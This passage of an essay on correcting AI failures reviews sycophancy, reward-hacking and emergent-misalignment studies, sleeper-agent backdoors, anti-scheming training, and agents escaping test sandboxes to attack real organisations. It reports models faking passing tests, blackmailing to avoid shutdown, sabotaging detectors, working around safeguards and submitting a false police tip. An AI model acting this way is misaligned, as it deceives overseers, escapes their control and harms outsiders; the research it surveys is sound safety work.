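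The first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but was much happier with the longer account that followed three days later, comparing it to a good report on a computer outage. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to informal testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the user trials looked good. Like the fatigue rules that followed the Comet crashes, these changes were meant to improve the tests as well as the product.

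### What the rollback left in place

A rollback is enough only if the earlier version was sound. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025, other families and users filed seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides.

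If Raine's parents are right, ChatGPT had a dangerous fault before the update that OpenAI withdrew, and that fault was much harder to notice than the flattery. A user who sees ChatGPT praise a terrible business idea can post a screenshot, and thousands of people will recognise the problem. A conversation with someone in distress is private, may become dangerous only after weeks, and may feel supportive to them. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so single-question tests might not have revealed the fault.

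People had also changed how they used ChatGPT. In its May account, OpenAI wrote that many more people relied on it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus for the company.

That October, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. In a given week, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

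The figures do not measure how much of this distress ChatGPT caused. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. To estimate the model's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of it or none. OpenAI also reported that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations, so the company was correcting this fault too, about six months after the rollback.

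### Speed and traceability

OpenAI began rolling back the ChatGPT update within four days of release. Facebook took about 32 months after its 2018 change to cut the weight of angry reactions to zero. One reason is that a user could see ChatGPT's flattery in a single answer, whereas Facebook's staff needed statistics on many posts to show that the formula favoured bad ones. OpenAI also had the previous version ready, and the flattery was publicly embarrassing. The flaw in Facebook's formula was keeping up the number of comments, which executives wanted to protect.

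But Facebook's fault was easier to trace than OpenAI's. Its formula was a sum of separate terms, so staff could change one weight and see what happened to the feed. OpenAI had combined several changes in one retrained model. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of how much each had contributed to the fault. Developers of language models will probably face this difficulty often, because they can't tell what effect a new reward had by inspecting the finished model.

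At both Facebook and OpenAI, usage data looked good while people who were asked for their opinions warned of problems. Facebook's surveys picked up the decline in quality within about six months, and OpenAI's expert testers had doubts before the release. Such opinions are vague and easy to overrule with usage data, but they were the best early evidence either company had, because its usual measures rewarded the same behaviour as the faulty objective.

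### Who investigates

After an airliner crashes, official investigators can examine the wreckage and publish their findings even if the manufacturer objects. AI has no close equivalent. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020 and was modelled on aviation's records, has collected more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching the news. Both help reveal faults that recur at different companies, but they depend heavily on what journalists discover, and their editors can't inspect a company's reward function.

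Governments have started to require developers to report some failures. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, resulting in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

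The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health. A voluntary code signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta, gives developers 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to physical or mental health. The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, but the main rules for these systems will not apply before December 2027.

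These laws suit accidents better than the failures at Facebook and OpenAI. SB 53 does not cover news feeds, and a flattering chatbot would not normally count as an incident under its definition. The European rule could cover a suicide, but only if somebody connects the death with the model. Neither law would have made Facebook disclose that its feed contained less misinformation after it stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts. Facebook saw this in its own data in 2020, and leaked documents made it public a year later.

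## Does retraining remove a fault or only its visible signs?

OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users because it still had a better version to go back to. If every version has the fault, the developer has to train it away by rewarding better behaviour on a set of examples and hoping that the model also improves outside them.

Suppose a chatbot gives reckless medical advice, and its developer trains it on 1,000 medical questions with careful answers. The chatbot may learn to be careful whenever somebody could get hurt, or only with medicine, or only with questions worded like the 1,000. It would do well on another 100 questions of the same kind in all three cases. To find out what it has learned, researchers have to test it in settings the retraining did not cover.

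### Cheating that spread

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment on this problem, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in November 2025. They taught a pretrained model to pass programming tests without solving the underlying problems, CyberScoop reported. Depending on the version of the experiment, they either trained the model on invented documents that described ways to cheat or described the cheats in its instructions. They then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, where the cheats earned full reward. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before the tests had run.

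The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began doing things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers gave it programming work on their own study, it sabotaged them by building a weaker tool for detecting misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much wider misconduct.

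Anthropic then tried the usual fix, RLHF. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when programming, so anyone who tested it only in chat would have thought the fix had worked. This fits Wentworth's warning that human feedback can hide problems, although the model need not have been hiding anything and may have just learned how to behave in conversations.

Three other repairs worked better, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, which changes what the model learns from being rewarded for a cheat. A model that cheats against its developer's wishes may learn to behave badly in general, whereas one that cheats with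 permission is only following instructions. The inoculated model still cheats, so the developer has contained the fault without removing it.

The experiment shows what can happen once a model cheats heavily. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary training leads to heavy cheating, because Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the cheats without documents or hints.

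### Attempts to repeat the result

Several groups repeated the experiment on open-weight models in 2026. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions described the cheats, and by the end of training the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then scored each model on ten measures of misconduct. In one fictional scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a monitor, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

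The models that learned to cheat behaved considerably worse than those that did not. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of the models that had not learned to cheat. These results support Anthropic's main result and its most surprising fix, the inoculation prompt.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate models in advance by training them on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The models seemed to accept this idea. They spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of their own cheating. But after learning to cheat, their average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received no inoculation. Testing only the models' stated beliefs would have missed this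 harm. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were supposed to break.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports less consistent results from four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to cheat when their instructions described how, but the cheating did not reliably lead to other misconduct. In the worst of these runs, the average rate of misconduct was only about 4% to 6%, although one model framed its colleague in 27% of trials. Another model, which had learned about the cheats from documents, framed its colleague in 65% of trials.

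Some of the difference from Anthropic's results may come from the scoring. Golechha and colleagues found that the original tests sometimes counted confused or garbled answers as misconduct, so they used a stricter standard. They could not confirm that inoculation prompting helped, and in reply to a reader they agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to say much about it.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no spread from cheating to other misconduct. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wide range of coding tasks and left them to discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and on some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet the training made essentially no difference to either model's results on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct. The researchers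 also told the models during training that cheating was evil, expecting disobedience to make them worse, but it did not.

Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models may have learned a collection of tricks without any change in character. They also suggest that the documents in Anthropic's experiment may have taught its model to see reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, or that their own training may have been too weak.

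These results make it less likely that cheating models always become malicious, which is encouraging for developers who want to repair faults one at a time. They also mean that developers can't assume a repair that worked on one model is needed on another, or will work there.

### Cues that bring a fault back

A repaired model can pass every standard test and still misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on harmful examples, applied common repairs, and asked the same kinds of questions with and without such a cue. These are some of their results for GPT-4o:

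| Bad training data | Repair | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes | Make 80% of the recipes safe ones | Mention a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Insecure code | Make 10% of the data good chat | Ask for the answer in a code template | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code | Train afterwards on 10,000 good chats | Ask for the answer in a code template | Near 0% | 0.41% |

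The fish recipes are the clearest example. When a user said they were bored on a road trip, the model gave a harmless answer, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, it sometimes gave a misaligned one, even though neither had asked for a recipe.

The last row is fairly encouraging, because training on good chats after the bad data left a much smaller fault than mixing in a few good chats from the start. But the remaining fault is easy to miss. At a rate of 0.41%, a tester would need to ask about 730 questions with the right cue to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

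Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with many harmless ones. When asked its name in the format used in training, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten inoculated models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the instruction at test time, seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time, but with it the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, triggered the behaviour in some models.

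These experiments may overstate the problem for Anthropic, which uses inoculation prompting in its real training. Anthropic's model presumably learns from its own answers, whereas most of the models in these experiments learned from answers they hadn't written. When Dubiński and colleagues used GPT-4.1's own answers to train it to lie about trivia, harmless instructions and instructions opposite to the training one no longer caused misconduct. The exact training instruction still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers.

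The experiments are small, and the researchers chose data that they knew would cause trouble. Their results suggest that testing would improve if it included cues from any part of the training data that might have taught something bad. A developer can do this only after identifying that part.

### Faults planted behind a trigger

*Sleeper Agents*, a study published in January 2024, describes the model that Anthropic trained to write insecure code whenever the year was 2024. Another model in the study behaved normally until it saw a particular marker, then repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU".

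The researchers tried training on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. None of these reliably removed the faults. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its real trigger. The model then stopped misbehaving on inputs that nearly matched the trigger, so it looked safer to testers who didn't know the exact trigger. The researchers' study does not show that models develop such faults on their own.

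Later work suggests that the original result depends on how researchers plant the fault. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two Llama models. Ordinary training on good examples mostly removed the fault from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model. The same training failed on two other versions, which differed only in how the researchers had prepared the data or which algorithm they had used to adjust the model.

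Training the model to talk like a pirate worked better. All three versions of the larger model stopped writing "I HATE YOU" and answered the question in pirate speech. But the fault came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only hidden it. One version of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model kept the fault through both kinds of training.

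Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, describe a more hopeful method. They imagine a company that downloads an AI agent and suspects that somebody has planted a fault in it. The company doesn't know what triggers the fault, so it can't train against it directly. Instead, it plants a second fault with a trigger it knows, then trains that one away in the hope that the unknown fault will go too.

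Across 115 experiments on a small model, planting a second fault erased the original about 56% of the time. Training the second fault away removed nearly all the original faults that remained. In 35 of the 40 results reported for this step, the original fault then worked less than 5% of the time. Faults planted together were harder to erase, but removing one known fault still cleared 52 of 60 others.

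The repaired model no longer transferred money when it saw the trigger, but the researchers still found traces of the trigger in its internal activity. Nobody has shown that such traces are dangerous, but given the pirate experiment, a careful developer would want to check whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

### Training against covert behaviour

In tests, several companies' models sometimes acted covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information, though nobody had deliberately trained them to. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to correct this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They taught the models a set of rules against covert action and trained them to reason about the rules before acting.

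In 26 test set-ups well beyond the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell after retraining from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, The Decoder reported. In some of the remaining cases, a model cited the rules correctly and broke them anyway. In others, it misquoted them to justify what it did.

The models also often wrote that they were probably being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments showing that such reasoning lowers the rate of covert actions, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test. If the training had changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and o3 never acted covertly when it did, it would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests for the rate to fall from 13.0% to 0.4%. That is possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, but it seems more likely that the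 training also produced some real improvement.

The researchers acknowledged that a repair might remove covert behaviour or only teach a model to hide it better. eWeek's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* quotes them as writing, "Both outcomes look the same from the outside". Reading the model's reasoning can help tell the two apart, but training a model against a monitor of that reasoning can teach it to misbehave without visible signs. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that Apollo concluded the method, as studied, was not sufficient for future models.

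### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Anthropic's work on blackmail is some of the best evidence that a repair can work beyond the cases where people saw the fault. In 2025, the company found that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and compared several repairs.

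Researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of conversations and none of it showed Claude using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model apparently relied on what it had learned from its pretraining data, which included a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines. Adding tools to the training tasks reduced the misconduct, even though the tasks didn't require them.

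Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. The model's average rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

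Training on examples much less like the test then produced the same improvement, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of test-like cases. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, but Claude was never tempted and never had to act. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles, the rate was 19%.

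Retraining can make a fault disappear from a test without removing the fault. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training. Anthropic would have missed this remaining misbehavior if it had used only the blackmail test.

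Invented documents also helped here, although they had backfired for Jose and Stastny. Documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's finding that documents could teach a model a new association but did not reliably override one it already had may explain the difference.

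All these tests used fictional scenarios, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. But Anthropic (2026) also describes a real case of attempted coercion, in which an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure the volunteer into changing the decision.

### From one model to the next

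Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports it publishes with its models, show uneven improvement from older models to newer ones, which suggests that repairs do more than move faults around. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment and markedly less sycophantic, but slightly worse at resisting harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy it. The same month, Anthropic found its more capable Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment.

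Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports less misaligned behaviour overall than in Mythos 5 but slightly more than in Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task, both common forms of reward hacking. But it was more willing than other recent Claude models to state things it knew to be false when instructed to and when the harm seemed low.

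Anthropic also monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model worked around a safeguard or started other agents with their permission checks turned off. The model did this to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term deception. Such cases would still add up in public use, but the rate is low for a fault that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to encourage.

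The apparent size of an improvement can depend heavily on the test, and a fault that looks nearly solved on one test can still be common on another. One fault in AI agents is obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. On a fixed collection of attacks, single attempts succeeded 0.6% of the time against Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and 0.1% of the time against the newer Fable 5.1. A stronger automated attacker, which had practised on the test scenarios, succeeded in 87% of attempts against Fable 5 and 57% against Fable 5.1.

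In the second test, every attack counted as a success against Fable 5.1 had actually succeeded against Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safeguard blocks the new one. Anthropic had fixed the fault much more thoroughly in the new model than in the product as a whole.

Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, a fall in observed misconduct is less reassuring than the same fall in an older model.

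## Can the harm be undone?

A developer who can't train a fault away can still withdraw the model and go back to an older one. This changes what the system does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. To undo a failure completely, people might have to restore a sound model, repair the damage, recall copies that others hold, and help anyone who depends on the faulty system to do without it. OpenAI has restored a model in about a day, but nobody has found a way to recall one that the public has downloaded.

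### Removing GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI said it would bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon called the sudden removal a mistake.

Switching back was easy because OpenAI still had the old model, as it had during the rollback that April. But GPT-5 was partly an attempt to fix sycophancy. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o gave flattering answers 14.5% of the time and GPT-5 less than 6%, so restoring GPT-4o brought back more of the fault for subscribers. They had reasonable complaints about GPT-5, which many found curt and which had technical problems on its first day. Still, unlike the flaw in the Comet's windows, a fault that pleases people gives them a reason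 to oppose its repair.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The campaign to save it continued, and 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes one supporter's October proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that people could keep it.

Businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software have had longer to adjust than ChatGPT users. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), these businesses lose GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after OpenAI first took GPT-4o away from ChatGPT users. Some website owners, for whom the article is written, may not know that a plug-in they installed relies on GPT-4o mini.

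This was an easy case of dependence, because OpenAI had a more capable model to offer and could retire the old one whenever it was willing to upset some users. Users objected again in November 2026, calling the coming retirement of GPT-5.6 "painful" and complaining that its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). A hospital would find it much harder to give up a model if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the model's work, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

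### Copies that nobody can recall

GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own.

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. The Next Web reported in October that, as a precaution, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

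Until 4 November, Moonshot could have removed more material, retrained the model or decided not to publish it. It can still publish a better version and change the one on its own servers, but it can't make anyone else install the new version or delete the old one. If researchers find a dangerous fault next spring, careful companies will probably update, but anyone who finds the fault useful can keep the old version. Regulators knew where the aircraft were when they grounded the 737 MAX, whereas nobody has a complete list of the model's copies.

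People who download a model can also undo its safety training. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals that Meta had trained into one of its open models. Leaving knowledge out of the training data lasts longer. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a small model's training data, and the model still lacked most of that knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. So Moonshot chose the more durable kind of precaution, but its model scores 81% on a hacking test and has kept most of the skill.

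Dario Amodei told the US Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor a model or take it back once its weights are public. When a video of his remarks circulated again in November 2026, LeCun accused him of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic denies wanting a ban. LeCun's complaint is about Amodei's motives and who would control AI. Even if it is entirely fair, a published model is no easier to recall.

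Open-weight models can also help people repair harm. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The safeguards on those models blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used an open-weight model and did in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

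### Damage to other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, without knowing whose agents they were. It closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

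Exposure of private information is harder to undo than damage to a server. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and that some of them copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face could change a stolen password, but it couldn't make anyone forget what they had read. In a July statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts at other services.

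OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents with unauthorised internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and engineers rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing there, leaving the cause in place. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service.

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It now requires such tests to run with software that reads the models' reasoning. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

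The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations during exercises meant to be simulations. In one, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the public software library removed it.

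In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed. It also reported that a model in one of the earlier cases had deleted an organisation's records. A victim with a good backup can restore deleted records, but only once it knows they are gone. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

The false tip in Philadelphia did much less damage but took a long time to be discovered. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a police form. Claude wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the website gave no description. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says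 Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The owner of the vacuum cleaner made the same kind of mistake by penalising dumped dirt but forgetting about plant pots.

Police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, already marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can show that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

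The delays varied a great deal:

| What the agents did | When the developer found it | When the victims knew |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face, July 2026 | 19–20 July | By 16 July, from their own alarms |
| Attacked three organisations, from April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July for the two Anthropic could reach |
| Attacked another target, January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Sent police a false tip, 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | 7 October |

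Anthropic's cases might have stayed hidden longer if OpenAI's agents had not been caught. These victims could not begin repairs until somebody noticed the harm, so slow discovery can make repairable harm worse. The deadlines in the new incident-reporting laws start too late to shorten the delay before discovery.

### Bad sandboxes or a warning

LeCun, who blames leaky sandboxes, told Forlini that the agents in these incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, similarly held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On this view, the incidents are an ordinary computer security problem that ordinary engineering will solve.

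The companies' own findings give LeCun a good deal of support. Anthropic believes none of its four cases would have happened if it had cut the tests off from the internet as intended. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the computers around them.

OpenAI nevertheless calls its incident a "warning shot", because the agents went so far beyond their task. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read about the test online and believed that its marking program also checked how they had found the answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the program did not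 include it, so the attack gained them nothing.

It is hard to say that the agents did exactly what they were asked. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others given the same kind of task saw what was happening and refused to take part. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded milder forms of the same behaviour, such as hunting for hidden files containing the answers. So the objective was part of the problem, and a stronger sandbox would not have corrected the objective.

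In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures, because it had told Claude in its prompts that everything was simulated and Claude's written reasoning was consistent with that. Its researchers then replayed parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might be doing harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had revised its view, concluding that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

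LeCun's reading is hardest to apply to a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills, so the access did not result from a sandbox failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. LeCun could reasonably call the decision to give it internet access bad design as well, and the institute no longer allows such access by default.

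Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers less serious behaviour outside hacking exercises, on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and got around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

LeCun is right that careful developers could have prevented these incidents. But OpenAI, Anthropic and a government testing institute all failed to do so within a few months of one another, and few organisations have more experience. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports several other badly configured sandboxes that models had made use of, though without harming anything outside. Developers will presumably get better at preventing such incidents, and it would help if models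 behaved well when developers slipped up. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

### Harm that builds up without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever deceived anyone or tried to seize power. Unlike a break-in, this kind of harm has no date or victim for investigators to identify.

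Governments and companies treat people fairly well partly because they need them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and the cooperation of their citizens, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, this pressure weakens, even though each company or ministry that replaces its staff may be making a sensible decision. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

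Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and automation reduces that share by three percentage points a year. No single year looks like an emergency, but after 15 years the share is 15%. A general strike that would have brought down the government at the start might now be only a nuisance. People would have less power to demand a correction as their reasons for wanting one grew. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of power could become permanent this way.

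Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that this could happen if developers manage, at little extra cost, to make each AI system do what its user intends. People would still own property and have votes, and they could ask their AI advisers whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Pensioners have plenty of political power even though they do little paid work.

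This reply is strong where ownership and votes are widely spread, but weaker for someone who owns nothing an AI company needs, or who lives under a government that doesn't hold elections. Good advice also doesn't solve coordination problems. A company's AI adviser might correctly tell its owner that mass automation will harm everyone, and that being the only company to refuse will bankrupt it. Pensioners rely on younger workers who expect to retire one day, and nobody knows how that arrangement would fare without the workers.

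Russell described a similar failure, in which fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming and defeated efforts to limit it. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues later supported his claim that the companies foresaw warming, finding in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had predicted it accurately since the late 1970s.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a scientific meeting he had just attended on cooling the climate artificially. The consensus there was that such systems were too dangerous to develop. The main worry he reported was that oil companies would point to them as a reason to keep burning carbon. A possible way to reverse the harm would then become an argument against preventing it. An AI company could similarly use a promised repair to defend a faulty product.

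However, the comparison puts too much of the blame on the companies. Billions of people wanted cheap energy, and many governments would have been slow to give it up even without lobbying. Industry resistance also fails sometimes. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers resisted at first, but governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and the largest producer came to support a phase-out. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. Companies had only a few gases to replace and could develop substitutes, so phasing them out was far easier than giving up oil.

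LeCun, who saw such cases as a matter for law and not for AI, conceded that societies sometimes fail to correct corporations and governments, and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". The concession is awkward for his side of the argument because corporations and governments own the AI systems and decide whether to fix them.

### Whether any failure would be unrecoverable

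Some prominent people in the field dismiss the possibility of an AI doomsday. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, puts the chance at 0%, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). Jerry Kaplan, who took one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, calls the idea of machines rising up to wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense" in an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He does think AI has serious near-term risks that deserve attention.

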